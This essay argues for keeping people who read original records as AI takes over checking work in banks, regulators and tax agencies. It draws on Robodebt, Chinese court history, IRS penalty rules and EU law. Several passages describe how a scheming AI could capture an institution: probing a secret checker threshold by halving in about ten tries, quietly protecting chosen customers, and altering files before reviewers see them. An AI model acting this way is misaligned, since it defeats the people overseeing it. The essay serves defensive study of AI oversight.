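Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. Oversight boards would still meet, but they would need additional AI to understand what the AI already in use had done.

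The nearest examples are countries that live on oil money, where governments depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. But Norway has a great deal of oil and a responsive government, although it was a democracy before it found the oil. Oil states show what can happen when a government stops needing taxpayers, but they still employ human clerks and police, and no government has yet stopped needing officials.

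If the argument is right, a government without human staff would have less reason to listen to people living beside an unsafe plant, even if no AI system was scheming. Unanswered complaints would then be a poor warning sign of capture, because complaints would go unanswered with or without it.

### Control through reports, queues and drafts

*The Chancellor Trap* uses cases from Chinese history to illustrate control over a ruler's paperwork. Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court and called it a horse, then prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. Everyone learned that they could be punished for reporting accurately. Tang emperors let palace eunuchs carry urgent military messages because the regular bureaucracy was slow, and the eunuchs came to decide which messages went first. News of a famine, for example, could reach the emperor only after he had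 approved a military campaign. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject it, but then he had to work out an answer himself, so he usually approved.

An AI system can do all of this work at once. Training that rewards human approval can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. Search software selects the documents that an official or another model reads, without showing which ones it left out. A language model then writes a fluent draft, and checking it takes nearly as long as doing the work without it. Officials also have a reason not to overrule the software, because they will take the blame alone if they turn out to be wrong.

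Routing cases by software can do great harm even while people still hold the jobs. The Dutch tax authority used software to decide which parents might be claiming childcare benefits fraudulently, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Case officers could in theory review each file, but according to *The Chancellor Trap*, the high-risk label worked as a presumption of guilt that they could hardly overturn.

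The paper also compares countries between 2016 and 2024. More capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after adjusting for the growth of each country's AI sector. Efficient administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them, but they may also fail less often, so this is weak support for the paper's warning. The court history is better evidence of how such control works, although a chancellor had rivals at court watching him.

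### Checks that a system can learn

An agency where nobody reads the originals will presumably add automated checks on its AI's output. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that such checks can themselves become a weakness. To use AI lawfully, a government has to turn vague legal standards into fixed criteria that give consistent answers and leave a record. The checking procedure then has to pass or flag every action, including the many whose legality is contested. Anyone who uses the procedure often enough can learn which contested actions it will pass.

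In Peterson's mathematical model, one government builds the system, and a later government that may want to abuse its power inherits the system. Better records and more uniform criteria help at first because they expose blatant violations. Once blatant violations have stopped, making the criteria still more uniform can increase the danger, because the new government can search for abuses that the criteria allow.

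Suppose an automated checker gives every draft licence decision a risk score from 0 to 1,000 and flags anything above a secret threshold. A system that can submit drafts with any score and see whether they pass can find the threshold in about ten tries by halving the remaining range each time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Twenty human reviewers would each have their own standards, so there would be no single threshold to find, and a reviewer who received ten nearly identical drafts might ask why.

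Peterson writes about human governments, but the reasoning seems to apply to an AI system working inside an agency too, because it could try many drafts quickly. However, real checks use many criteria, and an agency can limit the number of attempts. Peterson doesn't want governments to give up records or standard rules. A log of ten nearly identical drafts would be a good warning sign if someone read it.

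### Robodebt

Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, is an unusually well-documented case of a government removing people from enforcement. For years beforehand, the Department of Human Services compared what people on benefits said they earned with what their employers told the tax office. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files where the figures differed most. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, got detailed pay records from the employer. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the Royal Commission's overview, describes what replaced these reviews.

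The new system spread a person's employer-reported annual pay evenly over the year's fortnights, although the law based benefits on what the person actually earned each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would record income of A$500 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have been earning while on benefits. She would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier. If she didn't, the software would raise a debt and could add a 10 percent penalty.

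By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, which was how many files its officers had once reviewed in a year. It left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

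The department raised unlawful debts this way from July 2015, when staff still ran the process by hand, until November 2019. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

Putting people back into the process didn't stop the unlawful averaging, because they applied the same rule. In early 2017 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, introduced a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging, according to a summary of the commission's findings by the Attorney-General's Department (2023). Over the next three financial years, 52 to 66 percent of debt calculations still used averaging.

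### The people who objected

Officials knew about the fault before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging didn't fit the law. The Department of Human Services' analysis that year found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount calculated manually. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following March didn't mention averaging.

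Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, was in much the same position as the clerk in the licensing agency. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, quotes her warning in early 2016 that staff were "being asked to commit a fraudulent act". She told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then her director. In January 2017 she emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. Campbell failed to engage with her concerns, and the debts continued for nearly three more years.

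Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, asked to get outside legal advice, but her department refused. It later consulted the law firm Clayton Utz, whose draft advice of August 2018 said that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the invoice but left the advice in draft.

People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members cancelled debts because averaging couldn't prove them. A March 2017 decision found the practice unlawful. The department corrected the individual cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, but a further appeal would have made the issue public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that the absence of appeals shielded the government from bad publicity. Terry Carney, a law professor who ruled against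 the government on Robodebt five times, testified that he lost his tribunal post afterwards (The New Daily, 2024).

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, investigated the scheme in 2017. Social Services officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice, and gave him a false explanation when he pressed for it. His report said the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, intentionally misled him. Macdonald includes Wilson among the officials who had raised concerns about averaging in January 2015, so one of the early objectors later helped hide the problem.

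*The Chancellor Trap* blames the system for keeping complaints from reaching ministers in a form that made them act. The commission put more of the blame on the ministers. By January 2017 the press was full of reports of wrong debts, and the main body representing welfare charities had written to the minister explaining the fault. The government responded by attacking its critics in the media.

### What ended the scheme

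Two people took the government to the Federal Court over their debts in 2019. The department recalculated the first claimant's debt using other evidence, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. Deanna Amato brought the second case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income couldn't prove a debt without further evidence. The government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. Days later it formally settled with Amato, and the court declared that averaging was not enough.

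Until then, nobody involved could make the department change its rule for everyone. Taylor lacked the power, and the tribunal could only correct the case in front of it. A safeguard that relies on people noticing problems may therefore fail even when they notice promptly.

In Robodebt, officials did the concealing, not the software. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the software as a set of business rules that could take only specific, defined actions. Robodebt also sent letters to hundreds of thousands of people who had good reason to complain, whereas the owner of a dangerous plant won't complain about getting a licence.

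The commission could reconstruct events because the government handed over more than 958,000 documents, including emails. If the AI system kept the archive, a commission might find much less. But Robodebt survived as long as it did because ministers wanted the savings. Officials would have no such reason to protect an AI scheme they didn't know about, at least until exposing it would embarrass them.

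### Who could still notice

After the licensing agency's exit date, anyone who notices a slanted decision will probably be outside it.

| Who | Evidence they would have | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | A neighbour knows about the smell; the engineer who ran the pressure test may have kept a copy | Whether other plants get the same treatment |
| Courts | Whatever a judge can order the plant, the testing firm and the agency to produce | Anything that nobody brings to court |
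| Journalists | Many people's cases side by side, accident records and leaks | Harm that hasn't yet produced a victim |
| Rival agencies | Their own data, such as a fire service's record of call-outs | Matters outside their remit, or faults in software they also use |

The engineer may be the most useful of these, because the AI system can't alter her copy of the failed test. She would still have to find out that the agency had renewed the licence and question why it did.

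The tax office was in a similar position during Robodebt, since it supplied the income data. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) reports that a tax office director, Tyson Fawcett, asked the department in 2017 to "cease and desist" until it gave assurances about how it was using the data. The department insisted on continuing. A rival agency is a much stronger check if it is willing to cut off the data.

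Outsiders can also lose their independence by relying on the same model as the agency. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions may not reliably correct one another, because the same pressures to adopt AI act on all of them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends some changes that would help: publishing important first-level tribunal decisions on social security, opening the rules behind automated decisions to independent experts, and considering a body to audit such systems. The Australian Government has accepted the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons such systems cause harm.

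### Whether AI could refuse in people's place

Anthropic hopes its models will refuse some of the orders that people used to refuse. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, tells Claude to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the powerful to account, and whether the action depends on secrecy. It also lists helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control among the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument.

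Claude has more freedom to refuse than to report. It may raise concerns with the people it works for and decline to continue, but for now Anthropic wants it to rule out reporting to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough. An AI system in Colleen Taylor's job could therefore have told its superiors, which is about as much as she did.

Refusal also depends on recognising what the work is for. A request to help rig an election is easy to recognise, but the task given to Robodebt's software, dividing a year's pay by the number of fortnights, looked ordinary. An AI system steering an agency could likewise split its scheme into ordinary-looking tasks.

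Relying on such a document raises several legal objections. A company wrote it, as the title *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* suggests, and can rewrite it without asking voters or a court. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a model built for a specialised customer may follow different rules. Governments may also order AI that simply obeys, as O'Keefe and colleagues expect. Some people will instead object that a company's product shouldn't be able to obstruct an elected government. A law setting out which orders a government's AI must refuse would answer many of these objections, though courts would still have to settle contested cases.

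It is also uncertain whether training of this kind carries over to situations the developers didn't foresee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found some encouraging evidence in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training it on documents about its constitution, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. But training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score without improving its results in separate audits. A developer could therefore report excellent scores for refusing power grabs while the model's behaviour elsewhere had hardly changed.

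Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This evidence deserves more weight than one good result on fictional dilemmas, partly because Anthropic has no obvious reason to understate its success. Refusal training is still useful against a human plotter who makes a blatant request, but it offers little protection against an AI system that is itself scheming.

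### Whether AI would catch more than people do

The strongest objection is that human checkers aren't very good. Half of the frauds in ACFE's survey ran for at least a year, and IRS enforcement brings in only a small part of the tax that people don't pay on time. An AI system that read every record with equal care might do far better, and a government that kept people in these jobs to guard against a hypothetical scheme would let real criminals go free.

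AI is probably better than human analysts at catching ordinary crime, or soon will be. If the example bank's analysts catch 20 percent of money launderers and an AI agent would catch 50 percent, the bank should use the agent. But those rates only measure how well each catches customers who launder money. They don't show who would catch the agent if it deliberately protected 30 of those customers, and its excellent record on the others would make people less inclined to check.

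The objection is also weaker when many institutions make the same choice. Suppose a gang tries one laundering trick at ten banks, and each bank's own analysts have a 50 percent chance of catching it. If the teams work independently, the trick gets past all ten only about once in 1,000 times. If all ten banks instead buy copies of a model that catches 80 percent of tricks, each bank would catch more, but one trick in five would work at every bank, and no bank could warn the others. A bank regulator using the same model would miss those tricks too.

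Human teams aren't fully independent either, so their true chance of failing together would be higher than one in 1,000. But they would have to be very alike to fail together as completely as copies of one model.

### What several different models would fix

An institution could have models from different developers check one another. How much this helps depends on how often they fail together. Let *s* be the chance that a scheme falls into a blind spot all the models share, and *q* the chance that each one misses it otherwise. With *n* models:

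chance that all miss it = s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

Suppose any single model misses a scheme 20 percent of the time. The middle row of the table shows the case where half of those misses come from a shared blind spot, so *s* is 10 percent and *q* is about 11 percent.

| | 1 model | 3 models | 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that always fail together | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Different models with some shared blind spots | 20% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
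| Fully independent models | 20% | 0.8% | Almost 0 |

Adding a second or third developer's model is worthwhile, but after that nearly all the remaining risk comes from blind spots the models share. Some shared blind spots are likely because developers train on much of the same text and copy one another's methods. Nobody has measured how large these blind spots are for covert capture.

Using models from different developers is most useful against a hidden aim. If one developer's training goes wrong and gives a model such an aim, other copies of that model may well share it, but a rival's model is unlikely to. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude not to collude with other copies of itself, but all the copies come from the same training, so a failure to teach this would affect every one of them.

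Independent models can't make up for bad evidence. If the licensing system has already removed the failed pressure test from the electronic file, three models from three companies will all read the same altered file and rate the plant as safe. They need access to originals that the system can't change, such as the testing firm's own records.

Somebody also has to act on what the checkers find. A second model might flag that the summaries favour two owners, but the director might then ask the first model for an explanation and accept it. Robodebt's averaging continued for 15 months after Clayton Utz, which was about as independent as a checker can be, reached the right answer.

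## Keeping people in chosen jobs, and checking that it works

The example bank has good reasons to replace most of its 100 analysts, and a rule against doing so would probably not last through a bad financial year. But it can afford to keep a few people reading original records, as long as it chooses them for what their jobs let them see and decides to keep them before it needs to cut budgets.

### Which jobs, and how many people

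An institution can find the jobs whose loss would end the window by imagining each one gone and checking what everyone else would still see. Without the analysts, the AI agent would pick most of the records that people at the bank opened. Without the four internal auditors as well, it would pick all of them, and it could protect certain customers by never passing their alerts on. So the bank most needs to keep the auditors' random reading, which probably looks like a formality to everyone else there. The licensing agency most needs to keep the clerk's access to the original reports.

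The number of people depends on how much they have to read:

wrong decisions noticed = files read × share of files affected × share of those that readers recognise

Suppose the agent wrongly closes 30 of the bank's 30,000 alerts each month, and someone who opens the records recognises a wrong closure 60 percent of the time. The auditors read 200 alerts a month, so they would notice about one wrong closure every eight months. One would look like a mistake, but five involving the same accountant might make somebody suspicious, and the auditors would need about three and a half years to find five. If the bank moved ten analysts into the audit team and each read 300 random alerts a month, they would find five in under three months, at a tenth of what the bank now spends on analysts.

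Ten is a minimum, because people resign and go on leave, and the bank has to keep training a few analysts to replace them.

### Protecting what they see and whom they tell

The bank should draw the random sample from its payment-monitoring software's log of alerts, because if the agent supplies the list, it can leave some alerts out. The readers also need records that the agent can't change, and they should write down their own conclusion before they see the agent's. The licensing agency could ask testing firms to send each report to the clerk as well as to the software.

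The readers should report to the board's audit committee, which should also control their budget, because the head of compliance will probably have recommended the agent and may take each finding as a criticism. No manager should be able to lend the readers to another department for months, as the IRS did with more than a thousand of its employees.

### When a job may pass to AI

The last step is to write down the conditions for handing each job to AI, preferably before a vendor makes an offer. The conditions for the analysts' jobs can be fairly light, because the random readers would still be there. The agent should do at least as well as the analysts on known cases, and the bank should be able to bring people back within, say, three months.

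Before replacing the random readers, the bank should also want good evidence that the agent couldn't mislead competent staff for months, and a tested alternative that would detect it if it did. Neither exists yet, so the bank should keep the readers for now.

A new model inherits the access of the one it replaces, so a permission granted for one model shouldn't automatically cover the next. Repeating the whole approval every few months is unrealistic, so the bank could double the random sample for the first three months after each model change.

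### What the law already secures

The EU's AI Act has the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, mostly those with uses that the Act lists because they could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The current text of *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires developers to build these systems so that people can understand their limits, override and stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. This lets people intervene, but it doesn't require anyone to open a file.

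The Act is much stricter about software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, the Act sets a number of reviewers only for this software. But EU or national law can waive the requirement for police and border control.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank in the EU that installed an agent in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, unless replacing the model counted as a significant change.

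The bank's agent may not be high-risk anyway. The Act's entry on credit scoring, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, leaves out AI that detects financial fraud. A passage on artificialintelligenceact.eu also excludes some administrative AI from the high-risk law-enforcement category, including systems that tax authorities use and those that official financial intelligence units use to analyse money-laundering information. AI for licensing chemical plants doesn't obviously fit the high-risk list either. The list does include AI that public bodies use to grant or reclaim welfare benefits, and Robodebt reclaimed benefits with simpler software.

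Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, as the law firm Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains. The exceptions are explicit consent, necessity for a contract and authorisation by EU or national law. The person affected can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Courts have read the article broadly. IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision making rulings* describes the 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which applied the article to a company's credit scores because lenders relied on them heavily, so a nominal human decision at the end doesn't necessarily take software outside the rule.

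But Article 22 only protects individuals from decisions about themselves. It doesn't cover the company that owns an unsafe plant, which isn't an individual and won't contest its own licence, or the family next door, because the licence decision isn't about them.

Article 22 may also change. EU governments agreed a negotiating position on data protection in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that under the European Commission's original proposal, Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, makes the opposite complaint about the governments' May draft. That draft went back to a "right not to be subject" to automated decisions.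 It also kept the clarification that a contract can make automation necessary, even where a human could have decided, only in the explanatory notes.

US law protects people who report problems more than it protects the positions they hold. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids retaliation against most federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A clerk at a federal agency who reported missing pressure tests would probably qualify, though someone who had noticed only a run of odd errors might not. Other laws protect employees of listed companies who report fraud, and bank staff who report money-laundering violations. None of these laws stops an employer from abolishing a job for ordinary reasons. If the agency eliminated the clerk's job two years after her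 report, she would struggle to prove a connection.

### A signature that automation removes

Section 6751(b) of the US tax code shows how automation can end a human check without anybody repealing it. Congress added the section in 1998 to make sure that penalties fit the facts of each case, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS. Under the text that Tax Notes carried in November 2024, the IRS can't assess a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the person who determined it, or a designated higher official, has approved it in writing. The section exempts some specific penalties, such as those for filing or paying late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) listed the same exceptions that December, when it asked Congress to reform the rule. The Treasury had proposed regulations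 on the section in 2023, so the rules may have changed since.

Suppose two people each leave $30,000 of pay off their tax returns. An IRS examiner finds the first omission during an audit and proposes a penalty, which a supervisor has to approve. IRS software finds the second by comparing the return with the employer's report, and sends a letter. If the second person doesn't answer, the IRS can impose the penalty without anyone looking at the case. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS managerial approval requirements for penalties* reports that the IRS considers this allowed even when the post office returns the letter as undeliverable and the agency can't find another address.

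The US Tax Court accepted the exemption for such penalties in *Walquist v. Commissioner*, a case about taxpayers who hadn't reported some of their 2014 pay, according to Fox Rothschild's *Tax Court Holds That Supervisor Approval Requirement Does Not Apply to Penalties* (2019). The court reasoned that a program had calculated the penalty without a human examiner, according to a passage quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supervisory Review Not Required for Substantial Underpayment Penalty*. The supervisor's check applied only to penalties that people determined, so it lapsed for each kind of penalty that the IRS moved to software.

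The exemption is sensible for arithmetic, since a supervisor has little to add to a late-filing charge. It would be much harder to defend if an AI agent read a taxpayer's letters and decided that he had been careless. Congress wanted supervisors to review that kind of judgement about facts and circumstances, but here a program would have made it with no human examiner. It is unclear whether a court would call the resulting penalty "automatically calculated". A safer rule would base the signature requirement on the consequence for the taxpayer, for example by requiring a person to read the file before any penalty above $5,000, whether a person or a program proposed it.

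Even that rule would do nothing about penalties the IRS never proposes, because not proposing a penalty has never required a signature. An AI system protecting a few builders would not propose penalties against them.

### Comparing the measures

An institution can choose among several ways of protecting detector jobs, and each tends to fail differently.

| Measure | Main cost | How it would probably fail |
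|---|---|---|
| Staffing floor (a minimum number of people in the job) | Ten salaries a year at the bank, however good the software gets | The posts stay filled, but the work turns into approving lists |
| Random human reading of original files | Readers' time, nearly all of it spent on honest files | The sample is too small to show a pattern, or the AI system supplies it |
| Planted test cases | Several weeks a year to invent convincing cases and remove them afterwards | Readers learn to recognise the tests |
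| AI from several suppliers | A second contract, and people to settle disagreements | The models share blind spots, or managers drop the supplier that raises more queries |
| Automation tied to evidence about AI capability | Outside testing, and savings that arrive later | Results are ambiguous, and the institution reads them in its own favour |

If the bank could adopt only one of the five measures, it should choose random reading, because it is the only one that shows a person evidence an AI system hasn't selected. A staffing floor protects the readers from budget cuts, and planted cases show whether they are still paying attention. A second supplier is worth having but can wait. Tying automation to evidence about capability is sound in principle, but it is the weakest measure for now because nobody can yet measure well how long a model could conceal a scheme. A model able to conceal one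 might also hide that ability from its testers.

### Testing readers with planted cases

Suppose that over a year the bank slips 50 planted cases into the readers' ordinary work. In each, somebody has written a plausible but wrong reason for closing the alert. The readers know that tests happen but not when, and they catch 30 of the 50. That is a rate of 60 percent, with an approximate 95 percent range of:

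0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50)

This comes to about 46 to 74 percent. The bank can conclude that its readers do open the records and probably catch roughly 45 to 75 percent of cases like these. It also has a baseline for the following year. If readers then caught only 15 of 50, that would almost certainly be a real decline, whereas 26 could easily be chance. Narrowing the range to five points either side would take about 370 planted cases, more than most institutions could invent convincingly.

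The test should also count false alarms. Of the 3,000 alerts the ten readers open each month, about three would be part of the scheme, and the readers would recognise about two of those. If they also wrongly questioned 1 percent of the honest closures, they would send the audit committee about 30 false reports a month. A committee that gets about 17 false reports for every true one may stop reading them.

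The readers' 60 percent score is best treated as a ceiling on how much of a scheming AI system's activity they would catch. People wrote the planted cases, probably with past frauds in mind, but a capable system could learn which closures the readers question and stick to the kinds they miss. Readers might also spot a wrong closure without recognising that it is part of a scheme. To test for this, the bank could plant five cases that share an accountant and see whether anyone connects them.

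It should also follow each planted case to the end. Suppose the readers report 18 of the 30 they catch, and the committee acts on 9. Then only 18 percent of the planted cases lead to any action. The board should see that figure, which suggests fixing the reporting line before training the readers.

### The argument against moving slowly

All of this slows automation, which has its own dangers. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that a US government that adopts AI slowly may become unable to understand or supervise companies that adopt it fast. After a long delay, a crisis or an embarrassing failure might also lead agencies to install advanced AI in a hurry, with little testing and few experts of their own. By then the models would be more capable and so more dangerous to deploy carelessly, and the government would probably have fewer suppliers to bargain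 with.

The rush is the more serious objection here, because there is hardly any window if readers leave soon after AI arrives. Vaintrob's evidence of a gap is from early 2025, when private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to be related to AI, and the Defense Department held 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. Federal agencies have since listed many more AI uses, so the gap may have narrowed, though many of those uses were still pilots.

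Vaintrob also warns that agencies drop burdensome safeguards when they are short of capacity, especially in a crisis, and that clumsy safeguards can create a false appearance of safety. A law that made the IRS keep thousands of people reading returns by hand would be that kind of safeguard. Employing ten people to read randomly chosen returns is much easier to defend. The essay recommends safeguards that are easy to implement, keep working as AI improves and survive a crisis. Random reading is easy to implement and could survive a crisis, but it may not keep working as AI improves, since the readers won't improve as fast as the models. The essay also recommends keeping qualified staff who can step in if automated systems fail, setting clear limits on where government may use AI, and providing secure ways to report breaches of those limits.

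AI can also speed up the readers' work while they still examine the evidence themselves. It can put a customer's payments in order, translate a document or point to the page where a test result appears, and it can draft the report once the reader has decided. Software from another supplier could suggest more files, as long as the readers still check the random ones.

Some of the conflict remains. If AI help cut the time spent on each alert from 30 minutes to 10, the ten readers could cover 9,000 a month, but 21,000 would still go unread, and most of the savings come from not reading those. Some decisions, such as blocking a payment from a stolen card, can't wait for a person. Money is the hardest part for a government, because a reader's salary could instead pay for one of the technical experts that Vaintrob wants agencies to hire. A regulator that can afford only one has to weigh a present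 shortage of experts against a scheme that may never happen, and hiring the expert would be understandable.

### Signs that the arrangement is failing

A job can keep its title, salary and place on the chart long after it has stopped protecting anything. These signs are cheap to track, and each has an innocent explanation to rule out:

- *Near-total approval.* A high rate means little by itself, since nearly all alerts are false alarms. If readers questioned 2 percent of the agent's closures last year and 0.1 percent this year, either the agent has improved or they have stopped looking. Planted cases can show which.
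- *Seconds per case.* AI help may explain why an alert that took half an hour now takes ten minutes. It doesn't explain 40 seconds, and the log will show whether the reader opened the records.
- *Fewer internal reports.* A fall from 20 a year to 2 could mean fewer problems. It could also mean that the last person who reported one got a bad appraisal, so somebody from outside the department should ask the people who made earlier reports what happened to them.
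- *Unfilled jobs.* A floor of ten, with three vacancies and two people on loan, is a team of five.

The audit committee should decide in advance what happens when these appear, because the pressure to explain them away will be strongest when the savings are largest. For instance, if two appear in the same quarter, the committee could bar the agent from taking on new kinds of alert until the readers' score on planted cases recovers.
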